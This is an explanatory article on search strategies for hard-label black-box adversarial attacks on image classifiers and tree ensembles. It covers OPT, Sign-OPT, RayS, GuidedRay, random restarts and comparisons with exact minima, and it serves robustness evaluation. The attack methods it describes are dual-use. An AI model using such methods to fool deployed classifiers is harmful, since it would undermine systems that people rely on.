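# Search strategies for adversarial perturbations in black-box attacks on machine learning models

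## How an attack searches with query access alone

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a wrong prediction. The usual example involves an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice may change the label of a picture that the classifier had labeled correctly. Researchers compute such patterns chiefly to measure robustness, because the smallest change that alters the prediction for a given input is the limit of what the model can withstand there.

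How an attacker searches for that smallest change depends on what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's structure and weights, and so can use back-propagation to compute the gradient of a loss function with respect to the input and move the input along it. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, known as C&W, works this way and is the usual reference point for attacks with less access to the model.

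A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and each submission counts as one query. Under score-based access, the output includes the probability or score of every class, so the attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in scores. Under hard-label access, also called decision-based access, the output is only the predicted class. *GuidedRay* (2026) still uses this division, with transfer attacks as a further black-box category, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and tries it on the target model.

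Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts a particular class the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder and usually takes a bigger change. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) reports that on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, C&W needed an average perturbation of 0.99 for untargeted attacks and 1.42 for targeted ones. These sizes are ℓ2 norms (Euclidean lengths). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 1 is one pixel going from black to white, or a hundred pixels each changing by a tenth.

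Hard-label access is attractive for robustness testing because it works on any model that outputs a class, including decision trees, which have no gradient even for someone with full access to them. But at almost any point in input space, a tiny change leaves the predicted class the same. An attacker who tries to estimate a gradient from these outputs therefore gets zero, except for a sudden jump at the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes.

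### Measuring distance along a ray

Cheng and colleagues got round this by searching over directions instead of inputs. Fix the original input x. A search direction u is a vector pointing away from x, and the boundary distance along it is

g(u) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + r·u/|u|.

The function g(u) gives the length of the shortest step in direction u that makes the attack succeed. In a targeted attack, success means that the model predicts the target class. If no step in that direction succeeds, g(u) is infinite. The attacker searches for the direction u that minimises g(u), and the best adversarial perturbation is the shortest successful step in that direction.

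The distance to the boundary, g, is useful because it usually varies smoothly as the direction changes, whereas the predicted class only jumps. Cheng and colleagues plotted g in two dimensions for a neural network and for gradient-boosted decision trees (a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small trees), and it was continuous even for the trees. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still uses the same function, the shortest distance from the clean image to the boundary along a given direction, to describe Sign-OPT, a later attack in this family.

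No single query returns g(u), so the attacker has to measure it in two phases. In the coarse scan, the attacker queries points at regular intervals along the ray until the model misclassifies one. The boundary must then lie between that point and the one before it. In the binary search, the attacker queries the midpoint of this interval, keeps the half with one correctly classified end and one misclassified end, and repeats until the interval is short enough.

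One of the toy classifiers that Cheng and colleagues plotted makes the cost easy to count. It takes points in the plane and assigns class 1 if the squares of the two coordinates sum to at least 0.4, and class 0 otherwise, so its decision boundary is a circle of radius 0.632 around the origin. Let the original input be (0.2, 0), which is in class 0, and let the search direction point straight up, (0, 1). The true boundary distance is 0.6, since 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. An attacker who scans in steps of 0.25 and then halves the interval to a tolerance of 0.01 makes these queries:

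| Query | Distance r | Predicted class | Interval that holds the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | none yet |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.5938 | 0 | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.6094 | 1 | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |
| 8 | 0.6016 | 1 | 0.5938 to 0.6016 |

The attacker reports the upper end, 0.6016, because the prediction is known to be wrong at that distance. Eight queries have determined one value of g to within 0.01. Scanning from the start in steps of 0.01 would have taken about sixty queries. Each further halving of the error takes only one more query.

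The coarse scan can also cause measurement errors. Suppose the toy classifier had a second, small pocket of class 1 that the ray crossed between 0.30 and 0.40. The scan would query 0.25 and 0.50, miss the pocket, and go on to report 0.60 instead of the true value, 0.30. Binary search can't correct this because it only finds a place where the prediction flips, and only the spacing of the scan gives any assurance that it is the first such place.

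### From measuring to descending

With g measurable, the attacker can improve a direction by small steps. OPT, the attack in the 2018 paper, does it with finite differences. The attacker draws a random vector v, measures g at u and at the slightly shifted direction u + βv (with β = 0.005), and forms

s = [g(u + βv) − g(u)] / β · v.

−s points along v if the shift shortened the distance, and opposite to v if it lengthened it. A single estimate is very noisy in high dimensions, so OPT averages twenty of them and subtracts a multiple of the average from u, choosing the multiple by line search (trying several step lengths). Because neighbouring directions have similar boundary distances, OPT skips the full scan after the first measurement. It starts from the previous distance, moves out or in by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points, and then repeatedly halves the interval between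 them.

Even so, every estimate requires measuring another distance. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that each evaluation of g takes tens of queries and that one image takes around 20,000. To reduce this number, it uses only the sign of the change in distance, not its size. The attacker moves along the shifted direction by g(u), the boundary distance in the current direction, and makes one query. If the prediction there is wrong, the boundary along the new ray is nearer than g(u). If it is correct, the boundary is farther, unless the ray has already passed through an isolated pocket of wrong predictions.

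On the toy classifier, tilting the direction (0, 1) slightly to the right gives (0.1, 1). The point at distance 0.6016 along the new ray is roughly (0.26, 0.60), where the squares sum to 0.43. The prediction there is class 1, so the boundary is nearer in this direction. Tilting left instead, to (−0.1, 1), gives a point at roughly (0.14, 0.60), where the squares sum to 0.38 and the prediction is still class 0. Both queries therefore favour turning right. A step to the direction (0.5, 1) reduces the boundary distance from 0.60 to 0.52, and the minimum is 0.43, straight to the right. At the same tolerance of 0.01, OPT's local routine would have used seven queries on each of the two neighbours. It would also have needed a finer tolerance, since the tilt changes the boundary distance g by only about 0.02.

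Sign-OPT makes Q such comparisons with random vectors v₁, …, v_Q and takes the step

s = (1/Q) · Σ sign[g(u + βvᵢ) − g(u)] · vᵢ.

Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 after some tuning. They update u as before and remeasure g once per step. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, with pictures from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, the median perturbation fell below 3.0 in under 30,000 queries. The earlier hard-label attacks in the comparison needed more than 200,000. Cheng and colleagues also tried combining the same 200 answers more carefully, by solving for a vector that agrees with all of them, and it performed about the same.

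Two hundred yes-or-no answers give only a rough estimate of a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how closely the estimated gradient matches the true one in a version of Sign-OPT whose random vectors are mutually perpendicular. The expected value of γ² is (2(Q − 1)/π + 1)/d, where γ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, Q is the number of comparisons and d is the number of input dimensions. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, and 200 comparisons give a typical cosine of 0.20, an angle of about 78 degrees. At 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine drops to 0.03, which puts the estimate within two degrees of being perpendicular to the true gradient.

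Such steps still go downhill on average. The 2019 paper proves that if g is smooth, the expected size of its gradient after T steps is of order √d/√T + d/√Q. This convergence guarantee is modest because the second term does not shrink as T grows, and because a small gradient marks a flat place in g, which may not be the lowest. The flat place the search reaches depends on the starting direction.

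Two attacks from 2025 improve this local step without changing the objective. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARS-OPT, which adds momentum. It keeps a second vector that accumulates past steps, moves part of the way towards it, and estimates the gradient at that look-ahead direction. Against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, ARS-OPT had a success rate of 30.7% after 10,000 queries, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT. On another network, Inception-v4, its untargeted perturbations were slightly larger than Sign-OPT's from 4,000 queries on. Prior-OPT, the attack of Ma and colleagues, uses surrogate models, which are other classifiers to which the attacker has white-box access. It computes a gradient on each surrogate, measures how much g changes along that gradient on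 the target model, and weights the gradient accordingly. With one surrogate, the average perturbation on the network ResNet-101 after 2,000 queries was 7.1, compared with 21.2 for Sign-OPT. This gain is large, but it requires access to a surrogate as well as queries, and in long targeted runs against Inception-v4 Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT.

All of these are base attacks, local methods that improve a single direction. Other hard-label attacks also start from one adversarial input and refine it step by step, but they follow the decision boundary. The oldest, the Boundary attack of 2017, takes a random walk along the boundary. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's slope at the current point and uses the estimate to choose its next step.

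### What counts as success

Papers in this field report three measures. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for one input. Average distortion is the mean size of the perturbations found across all test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds a perturbation within both the query budget and a fixed size limit.

Whether an attack succeeds under the last definition depends mostly on the size limit. Without a limit, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as a success. A ray search begins from a direction along which the prediction is already wrong at some distance, such as the direction towards a picture of another class, so the attacker has an adversarial input before the first improvement step, though a heavily distorted one. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) write in *BOSH* that hard-label attacks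 "always output a successful attack". In the OPT experiments, all three attacks, including C&W, succeeded on 100% of the images, so the comparison had to rest on distortion and query counts.

The budget matters as much. The 2019 Sign-OPT paper gives success rates on MNIST for untargeted attacks with a size limit of 1.5:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 14,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
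| Boundary attack | 1% | 1% | 16.3% |
| OPT | 3% | 18% | 36% |
| Guessing Smart | 41% | 42% | 43% |
| Sign-OPT | 46% | 84% | 94% |

Guessing Smart is a variant of the Boundary attack that draws its random moves from a biased distribution. It makes most of its progress early and then stalls. On MNIST this only weakens its results relative to other attacks, but on ImageNet, with a limit of 3.0, the ranking of the attacks depends on the query budget. At 4,000 queries, Guessing Smart succeeds on 12% of images and Sign-OPT on 8%. At 160,000 queries, Guessing Smart is still at 12% and Sign-OPT has reached 90%.

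Success rates also depend on the limit on perturbation size. Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on an MNIST network of the same design and report a success rate of 49%. They used about 25,000 queries per image, well above the largest budget in the table, but their limit was 1.0 rather than the table's 1.5. Published limits for ImageNet differ even more. The Sign-OPT paper uses 3.0, *BOSH* uses 1.4, and the two papers from 2025 use √(0.001·d), or about 12.3 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Success rates from these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

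Average distortion doesn't require choosing a limit, but a few images on which the search has barely begun can dominate the mean. After 4,000 queries on ImageNet, the Boundary attack's average was 209.63, which mostly reflects how little progress it had made. Cheng and colleagues preferred the median for their main comparisons.

### Why every result is an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial perturbation of size 0.8, the smallest adversarial perturbation at that input is at most 0.8, and one more query confirms this. Failing to find a smaller one doesn't show that none exists. The attacker may not have tried the right direction, the coarse scan may have skipped a small adversarial region, or the search may have needed a few hundred more queries than the budget allowed.

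The perturbation an attack finds at an input x therefore has size r(x) ≥ r*(x), where r*(x) is the size of the true smallest perturbation. As a result, the measured average distortion is at least the true average, and the success rate at a given distortion limit is at most the true share of vulnerable inputs. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, and averaging over test images does not correct this because the errors never cancel.

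For a few models, the true minimum perturbation can be computed and compared with what attacks find. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) makes this comparison for gradient-boosted trees on MNIST, using integer programming to find the exact minimum and measuring size as the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Sign-OPT's perturbations were 13.93 times the true minimum, so judging this classifier by Sign-OPT alone would overstate its robustness about fourteenfold. HopSkipJump's perturbations were 8.36 times the minimum, and those of the paper's own method, which exploits the structure of trees, were 2.07 times.

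Attacks on neural networks seem to get closer to the smallest possible perturbation, at least on small networks with white-box access. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses formal verification to obtain the true minimum on a small MNIST network, and finds C&W within 12% of it. This result does not carry over to hard-label searches, which have far less information per step, or to larger models, where nobody has the exact minimum for comparison.

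An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that can be broken, and a better search can show this even when the true share is unknown. Xiao and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with five methods at a perturbation size limit of 1.0. The success rate was 41% with the Boundary attack, 49% with Sign-OPT, 60% with C&W and 67% with their own BOSH, which wraps a wider search around Sign-OPT. With the Boundary attack alone, 59% of the images would have passed as robust. BOSH broke some of these, amounting to at least 26% of all the images (67 less 41, the minimum, which assumes that BOSH also broke every image that the Boundary attack broke).

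White-box results are also only upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation. For the same network design on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour pictures in ten classes), the average C&W perturbation is 0.10 in the OPT paper, 0.12 in *BOSH* and 0.25 in the Sign-OPT paper. Each paper drew its own hundred test images, which explains some of the spread, but tuning probably explains more. The OPT paper searches for the best value of C&W's main parameter on every image, and warns that earlier comparisons made hard-label attacks look better than they were by leaving this out. Sign-OPT's 0.13 is a good result for a hard-label search, but the C&W figure of 0.25 that it beats is a loose bound, since C&W reached 0.10 in the OPT paper.

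Perturbation sizes found by an attack are least reliable for comparing models. If an attack finds perturbations twice as large on a tree ensemble as on a neural network, the sizes alone don't show whether the trees are more robust or their boundary is just harder to search. Integer programming could settle the question by finding the smallest perturbation exactly, but it took 375 seconds per image on the MNIST trees, compared with 3.7 for Sign-OPT, and the exact problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general.

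## Local minima and random restarts

A base attack stops at a local minimum of g, a direction where no small change shortens the distance to the decision boundary, even if the boundary is closer in some other direction.

The toy classifier with the circular boundary has a single minimum, so a local search finds it from almost any start. Suppose the model also predicts class 1 wherever the first coordinate is below −0.15, which adds a flat wall to the boundary and creates a second minimum. From the original input (0.2, 0), the boundary is now 0.35 away straight to the left and still 0.43 away straight to the right. The wall and the circle meet at two corners, one above and one below, each 0.71 from the input. An attacker who starts with the direction straight up, where the boundary is 0.60 away, turns right because the distance falls that way, and stops at 0.43. To reach the minimum at 0.35,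 the attacker would have to turn left past the upper corner, and the distance rises until that corner.

A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a search ends at that minimum. In the toy example, the basin of the shorter perturbation contains every direction within 60 degrees of straight left, about 34% of the circle, so about two in three random starts end at a perturbation 24% longer than necessary. In the ten-dimensional version, with a sphere and a flat wall, the better basin contains only about 6% of random directions, and in a hundred dimensions it contains fewer than one in a million. These odds don't carry over to real image classifiers, which have many more than two minima, but a basin that looks wide in two dimensions can contain a tiny fraction of the directions in a high-dimensional space.

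More careful local steps don't solve the problem of local minima. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the number of comparisons Sign-OPT makes per step affected how fast the attack converged but not the distance it converged to.

### How far apart the end points lie

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by attacking a single MNIST image from about 400 random starts and recording the ℓ2 size of each final perturbation:

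| Attack | Model | Range of final sizes |
|---|---|---|
| C&W (white-box) | neural network | 1.41 to 1.47 |
| Sign-OPT | neural network | 1.36 to 1.55 |
| Sign-OPT | boosted trees | about 0.5 to 1.5 |

On the network, an unlucky Sign-OPT start gives a perturbation 14% larger than a lucky one, and on the trees it gives one three times as large. These results come from one image, so they show that the spread exists but not how wide it usually is. They also show that agreement between runs is weak evidence of a good answer. The C&W runs agree closely, but the best Sign-OPT run found a smaller perturbation than any of them.

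Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attacks can move. Hard-label attacks update only points on the decision boundary, while C&W can also pass through the regions on either side. That might help an attack that takes long steps, but it shouldn't matter much with short ones. C&W minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the prediction is still correct. In the toy example, the boundary point 0.43 to the right is also a local minimum of that sum if the penalty is heavy enough. Moving outward or along the circle increases the perturbation's size, and moving inward triggers the penalty.

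The two attacks may also have started differently. Sign-OPT's random starting directions can point in any direction. In a separate experiment with C&W, Xiao and colleagues drew the starting points within 0.3 of the image, much closer than the roughly 1.4 at which the attack ended. If the 400 C&W runs also started that close to the image, they would have tended to end close together whether or not the attack could leave the boundary.

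The tree result is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Sign-OPT stays on the boundary for both models, but its end points span 0.19 on the network and about 1.0 on the trees. Only the shape of the boundary can account for that difference. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes a white-box attack that performs well even though it has an image on the boundary at almost every iteration. Its results showed that established attacks had made models look too robust.

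A weaker version of the explanation, that the result depends on how far a single step can reach, has better support. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* compares greedy white-box searches on boosted trees for MNIST that differ in what counts as a neighbouring point. One search changes a single feature at a time, just enough to cross a split threshold, and its average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.229. Another moves one tree at a time to a different leaf, which can mean changing several features together, and its average was 0.081. The second search can escape local minima that trap the first. Sign-OPT tests only slight changes to its current direction, so it cannot take such large steps.

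### The value of a restart

The obvious remedy is random restarts: run the base attack from several random directions and keep the shortest perturbation. Let p be the probability that one start lands in a good basin. It misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent starts all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one of them succeeds with probability

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each random start succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79 for 30 starts and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99 for 100. The first start adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the 31st about one, and the 101st 0.03. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs roughly 3/p starts (59 if p is 0.05 and 299 if p is 0.01).

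Implementations differ in what they count as one start. In the untargeted experiments of Cheng and colleagues, Sign-OPT measures g along 100 random directions and begins from the one with the smallest value. There, p is the chance that this whole procedure, rather than a single random direction, lands in a good basin.

Correlation between starts usually lowers the probability of success. If thirty starts fall into ten groups of three, and the members of each group always end in the same basin, the attacker has only ten independent tries, and the probability drops from 0.79 to 0.40. With thirty identical starts, it is 0.05, the same as for a single start. But correlation helps if the starts are spread apart. In the toy example, three independent starts find the shorter perturbation with probability 0.71, while three starts spaced 120 degrees apart always find it, because one of them must lie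 within 60 degrees of straight left.

A success rate over many images also departs from the formula, even when the starts are independent, because p differs from image to image. Suppose half the images have p = 0.10 and the other half have no adversarial perturbation within the size limit. The average p is 0.05, but thirty starts break 48% of the images instead of the 79% that the formula gives for that average, and no number of starts will break more than 50%.

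### What restarts achieved on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT with different numbers of starts on 100 MNIST images, counting a perturbation below 1.0 as a success:

| Starts | Average ℓ2 size | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 49% | 25,456 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 57% | 771,283 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 63% | 1,268,392 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 65% | 2,567,382 |

The query count grows in proportion to the number of starts, while the gains from additional starts diminish. Up to thirty starts, each additional one reduced the average perturbation by about 0.003. The reduction per start fell to 0.002 between thirty and fifty starts, and to 0.0006 between fifty and a hundred. The success rate changes less smoothly because each percentage point is a single image. The attack succeeded on eight more images with the first 29 additional starts, six more with the next 20, and two more with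 the last 50. Those last 50 starts required about 1.3 million more queries for each of the 100 images, or 65 million queries per additional success.

Any search that keeps the best of k results would show some of this improvement. If end points were spread evenly between 1.36 and 1.55, the best result would average 1.455 with one start, 1.366 with thirty and 1.362 with a hundred, so nearly all of the gain would come within the first thirty starts.

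The success rates show that p, the chance that a single start succeeds, varies widely between images. The attack still failed on 35% of the images after a hundred starts. If every image had the same 49% chance on each start, the attack would have succeeded on 97% of them within five. One start is nearly always enough for many of the images, and restarts rarely help with most of the others.

Treating the longer runs as continuations of the shorter ones gives a rough estimate of p for the difficult images. Of the 51 images that survived the first start, eight broke over the next 29 starts. If all 51 had the same p, it would be about 0.6%, and the overall success rate after a hundred starts would be 72%. The observed rate was 65%, which suggests that some of the remaining images have a much smaller p or cannot be broken at this limit.

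The image in the 400-start experiment is one such case. The smallest perturbation Sign-OPT found for it on the network was 1.36, so at a limit of 1.0 the attack fails with either one start or 400. Four hundred failures imply with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a single start succeeds, is below about 0.75%, but they don't show that it is zero. In the hundred-restart experiment, BOSH, which draws new directions during the search, reached a 71% success rate, so at least some of the images on which all the restarts failed were breakable.

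### Comparing attacks with the exact minimum on trees

Random restarts can find a better minimum, but they can't show how far the best one found is from the global minimum. For tree models, integer programming can determine this gap, though *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still describes the amount of computation required as large.

A tree only compares features with thresholds, so a finite list of yes-or-no answers determines its prediction. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the usual formulation of the attack as a mixed-integer program. The program represents each comparison by a variable and adds constraints that keep the answers consistent. For instance, a feature below 0.3 must also be below 0.5. A general-purpose solver then looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction, but it can run out of time on a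 large ensemble.

On small single trees, hard-label search finds perturbations close to the minimum. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), the average ℓ∞ perturbation found by the hard-label attack OPT was within 10% of the exact minimum on two datasets: 0.189 compared with 0.173 on a breast-cancer dataset with ten features, and 0.065 compared with 0.060 on a diabetes dataset with eight features.

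Ensembles are much harder. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) ran OPT on nine boosted ensembles along with the exact method, and *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* later attacked the same nine with Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, using one start each. Here are the average ℓ∞ perturbations for eight of them, as multiples of the average exact minimum in the same paper:

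| Dataset | Features | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Webspam | 254 | 36 | 16 | 29 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 3.4 | 11.9 | 5.0 |

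The ratios are approximate because, for the slowest ensembles, the exact average covers only 50 inputs and the attack averages cover up to 500. Still, the attacks clearly come closer to the minimum when there are fewer features. With up to 54 features, they are mostly within a factor of three of it, and with 254 or more the factor ranges from three to 36. Having more trees does not always widen the gap. Sign-OPT came much closer to the minimum on the HIGGS ensemble, which has 300 trees, than on the webspam ensemble, which has 100.

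Sign-OPT needs far fewer queries than OPT on neural networks, but OPT ended closer to the minimum on trees for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A ranking of attacks on neural networks is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for trees.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* uses three small trees on a square to illustrate how a search can get stuck in a local minimum. The trees' combined boundary is a staircase. A search along it stops at point a, although another adversarial point, b, is closer to the original input. The path from a to b passes through the corner (5, 10), which is farther from the original input than a, so a search that accepts only improvements never takes it.

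Errors of this size also distort comparisons between models. In the same paper, training MNIST trees to resist perturbations raised the exact minimum from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of 19, but raised Sign-OPT's average only from 0.195 to 0.513, a factor of 2.6. Someone relying on Sign-OPT would correctly conclude that the training helped but would miss most of the improvement, because Sign-OPT's average is nearly fourteen times the minimum on the ordinary trees and less than twice the minimum on the robust ones.

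Restarts would narrow these gaps, but probably not close them. The paper also tests between 1 and 40 starts per input and reports that more starts can give smaller perturbations, with computation rising in proportion. On MNIST trees in the ℓ2 norm, Sign-OPT's single-start average was 1.20, 28 times the exact minimum of 0.043. Across Xiao and colleagues' 400 starts on a boosted tree model, the largest perturbation was about three times the smallest. The comparison is loose because the models and inputs differ, but a gain of that size would still leave Sign-OPT at about nine times the minimum. Restarts also save little time for an evaluator who has access to the trees. One Sign-OPT run took 8.7 seconds per image and the exact solution took 32.5 seconds, so four starts take longer than finding the exact minimum.

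## Choosing the starting directions

Random restarts use many queries, partly because each new start ignores what the attacker already knows about images and classes. The attacker can instead choose starting directions using prior information, such as a picture of the target class or statistics of the original picture. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019), an early paper on this idea, found that the performance of black-box attacks depends heavily on where they begin. Copying small patches from other images into the original, and starting from the result, cut the queries a Boundary attack needed on ImageNet by 81%.

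A direction u is feasible if the ray along it reaches the wanted class at some distance, so that g(u) is finite. It is good if that distance is within the size limit or only slightly above it. In an untargeted attack, feasible directions are common, and the main difficulty is finding good ones. In a targeted attack, an attacker who considers only certain kinds of direction may use most of the query budget to find a single feasible one.

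### Sign directions and block flipping

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) limits the search to sign directions, in which every pixel value moves up (+1) or down (−1) by the same amount. An image with n values has 2ⁿ such directions. The restriction suits the ℓ∞ norm because that norm measures only the largest change to any value, so moving the other values just as far doesn't increase it. Chen and Gu also cite earlier findings that white-box attacks under this norm mostly end at corners of the allowed region, where every value has changed by the full limit.

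A flat decision boundary shows what is at stake in the choice of signs. Suppose the prediction changes once the weighted sum of the changes, Σ wᵢδᵢ, reaches a margin m. Moving every value by r along the sign direction d gives a sum of r · Σ wᵢdᵢ, so the boundary distance is

g(d) = m / Σ wᵢdᵢ

if the sum is positive, and infinite otherwise. The best direction copies the sign of every weight and reaches the boundary at m / Σ|wᵢ|. A random sign direction agrees with about half the weights, so most of the sum cancels. It has an even chance of being feasible, but with 3,072 values and normally distributed weights, a typical feasible one is about 44 times as long as the best.

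RayS starts from the all-ones direction, which increases every pixel value and, since values can't exceed 1, eventually produces an all-white image. It then flips the signs in one block of the direction and makes a single query along the new direction at the shortest distance found so far, much as Sign-OPT does. RayS keeps the new direction only if the model misclassifies the image at that point, in which case it measures the new direction's distance to the decision boundary by binary search.

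RayS starts with large blocks because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. It flips the signs of the whole vector, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. In the flat example, flipping a block shortens the distance exactly when Σ wᵢdᵢ over that block is negative. Flipping a block that mixes right and wrong signs therefore gives only part of the possible gain, or none.

Chen and Gu prove that the version of RayS that flips one value at a time, given enough queries, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. On a flat boundary, that direction is the best one. On a curved boundary, two flips may help together when neither helps alone, so the search can stop at a local minimum. Normal query budgets are also too small for the guarantee to apply. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and after 10,000 queries RayS is at best flipping blocks of about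 18 values.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 using ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images, compared with 36.0% for Sign-OPT and 19.9% for HopSkipJump. Chen and Gu acknowledge that some of this gap comes from the choice of norm, because Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2.

RayS also exposed models that only looked robust. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 75.3% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, but only 46.9% under RayS. On a model with standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 50.6% accuracy compared with 54.0% under RayS.

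### Directions from images of the target class

The all-ones start works much less well when the attacker needs one particular class. *GuidedRay* ran RayS on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class, and RayS found no feasible direction for any of them in 10,000 queries. Until RayS finds a feasible direction, it accepts no flips, so every candidate is the all-ones direction with one block flipped. As the blocks shrink, the candidates become nearly identical. *GuidedRay* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between pairs of the first 200 candidates, which matches the value implied by the block sizes.

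The GuidedRay attack takes its candidate directions from a reference image that the model already assigns to the target class. It subtracts the original image from the reference and keeps only the sign of each difference. For example, if the original has values (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the reference has values (0.6, 0.5, 0.1), the differences are (0.4, −0.1, −0.8) and the sign direction is (+1, −1, −1).

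GuidedRay then uses one query to test the point on the ray at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the reference. In the example, each value moves by 0.52, the root mean square of the differences between the original and the reference, so the test point is (0.72, 0.08, 0.38). If the model predicts the target class there, the direction is feasible. GuidedRay then finds the boundary by binary search and refines the direction with RayS's block flipping.

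If the test fails, GuidedRay discards the direction, although the ray might reach the target class at some other distance. It then randomly alters the reference by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and tests the new candidate. In the targeted experiments, this continues until a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

The test point differs from the reference because taking signs discards the sizes of the differences. The plain direction from the original to the reference, from which HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT start, is always feasible. To see how often a sign direction stays feasible, *GuidedRay* scanned 200 distances along each ray for 5,000 originals per dataset:

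| Dataset | Classes | Feasible, from an image outside the target class | Feasible, from a target-class image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Using a target-class image nearly doubles the chance on CIFAR-10 and raises it about nineteenfold on ImageNet, but taking signs still loses the target class for about 90% of the ImageNet pairs.

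*GuidedRay* also reports that the one-query test accepts 42.7% of target-class directions on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet. These figures conflict with the scans, because any direction that passes the test is feasible, and the test can't accept 47.2% of directions if only 10.1% are feasible. The scans look more believable, since GuidedRay found a feasible direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images with one reference and up to 10,000 tests per image. The conflict may arise because the scans clip pixel values to the valid range, while the formula for the test point has no clipping.

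The table below shows the share of images for which each attack found any feasible direction within 10,000 queries, and the share of images on which it succeeded within 5,000 queries. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet.

| Measure | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible direction found | RayS | 41.6% | 13.5% | 0% |
| | GuidedRay, 1 reference | 90.6% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
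| | GuidedRay, 10 references | 98.5% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Attack success | RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| | Best other attack | 69.5% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| | GuidedRay, 1 reference | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| | GuidedRay, 10 references | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |

The best other attack was HopSkipJump on ImageNet and Bounce, a 2024 attack that follows the decision boundary, on the other two datasets. Both received one reference, so the fair comparison is with GuidedRay's single-reference row. GuidedRay leads there by 4 to 12 percentage points, even though both other attacks start with a feasible direction. Those directions are poor for this norm.

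On ImageNet, GuidedRay's success rate is almost as high as its rate of finding a feasible direction, so finding one is the main obstacle. This is partly because the perturbation limit is generous, allowing every value to change by a fifth of its range. On CIFAR-100 the gap is wider because more of the failures come from feasible directions that never improve enough for the attack to succeed.

Most of the gain over RayS comes from trying many candidate directions. *GuidedRay* also tested a version of RayS that starts from the sign direction of one reference, without screening, and it did only modestly better than plain RayS on CIFAR-100. This fits the scans, where a single target-class direction was feasible about 12% of the time.

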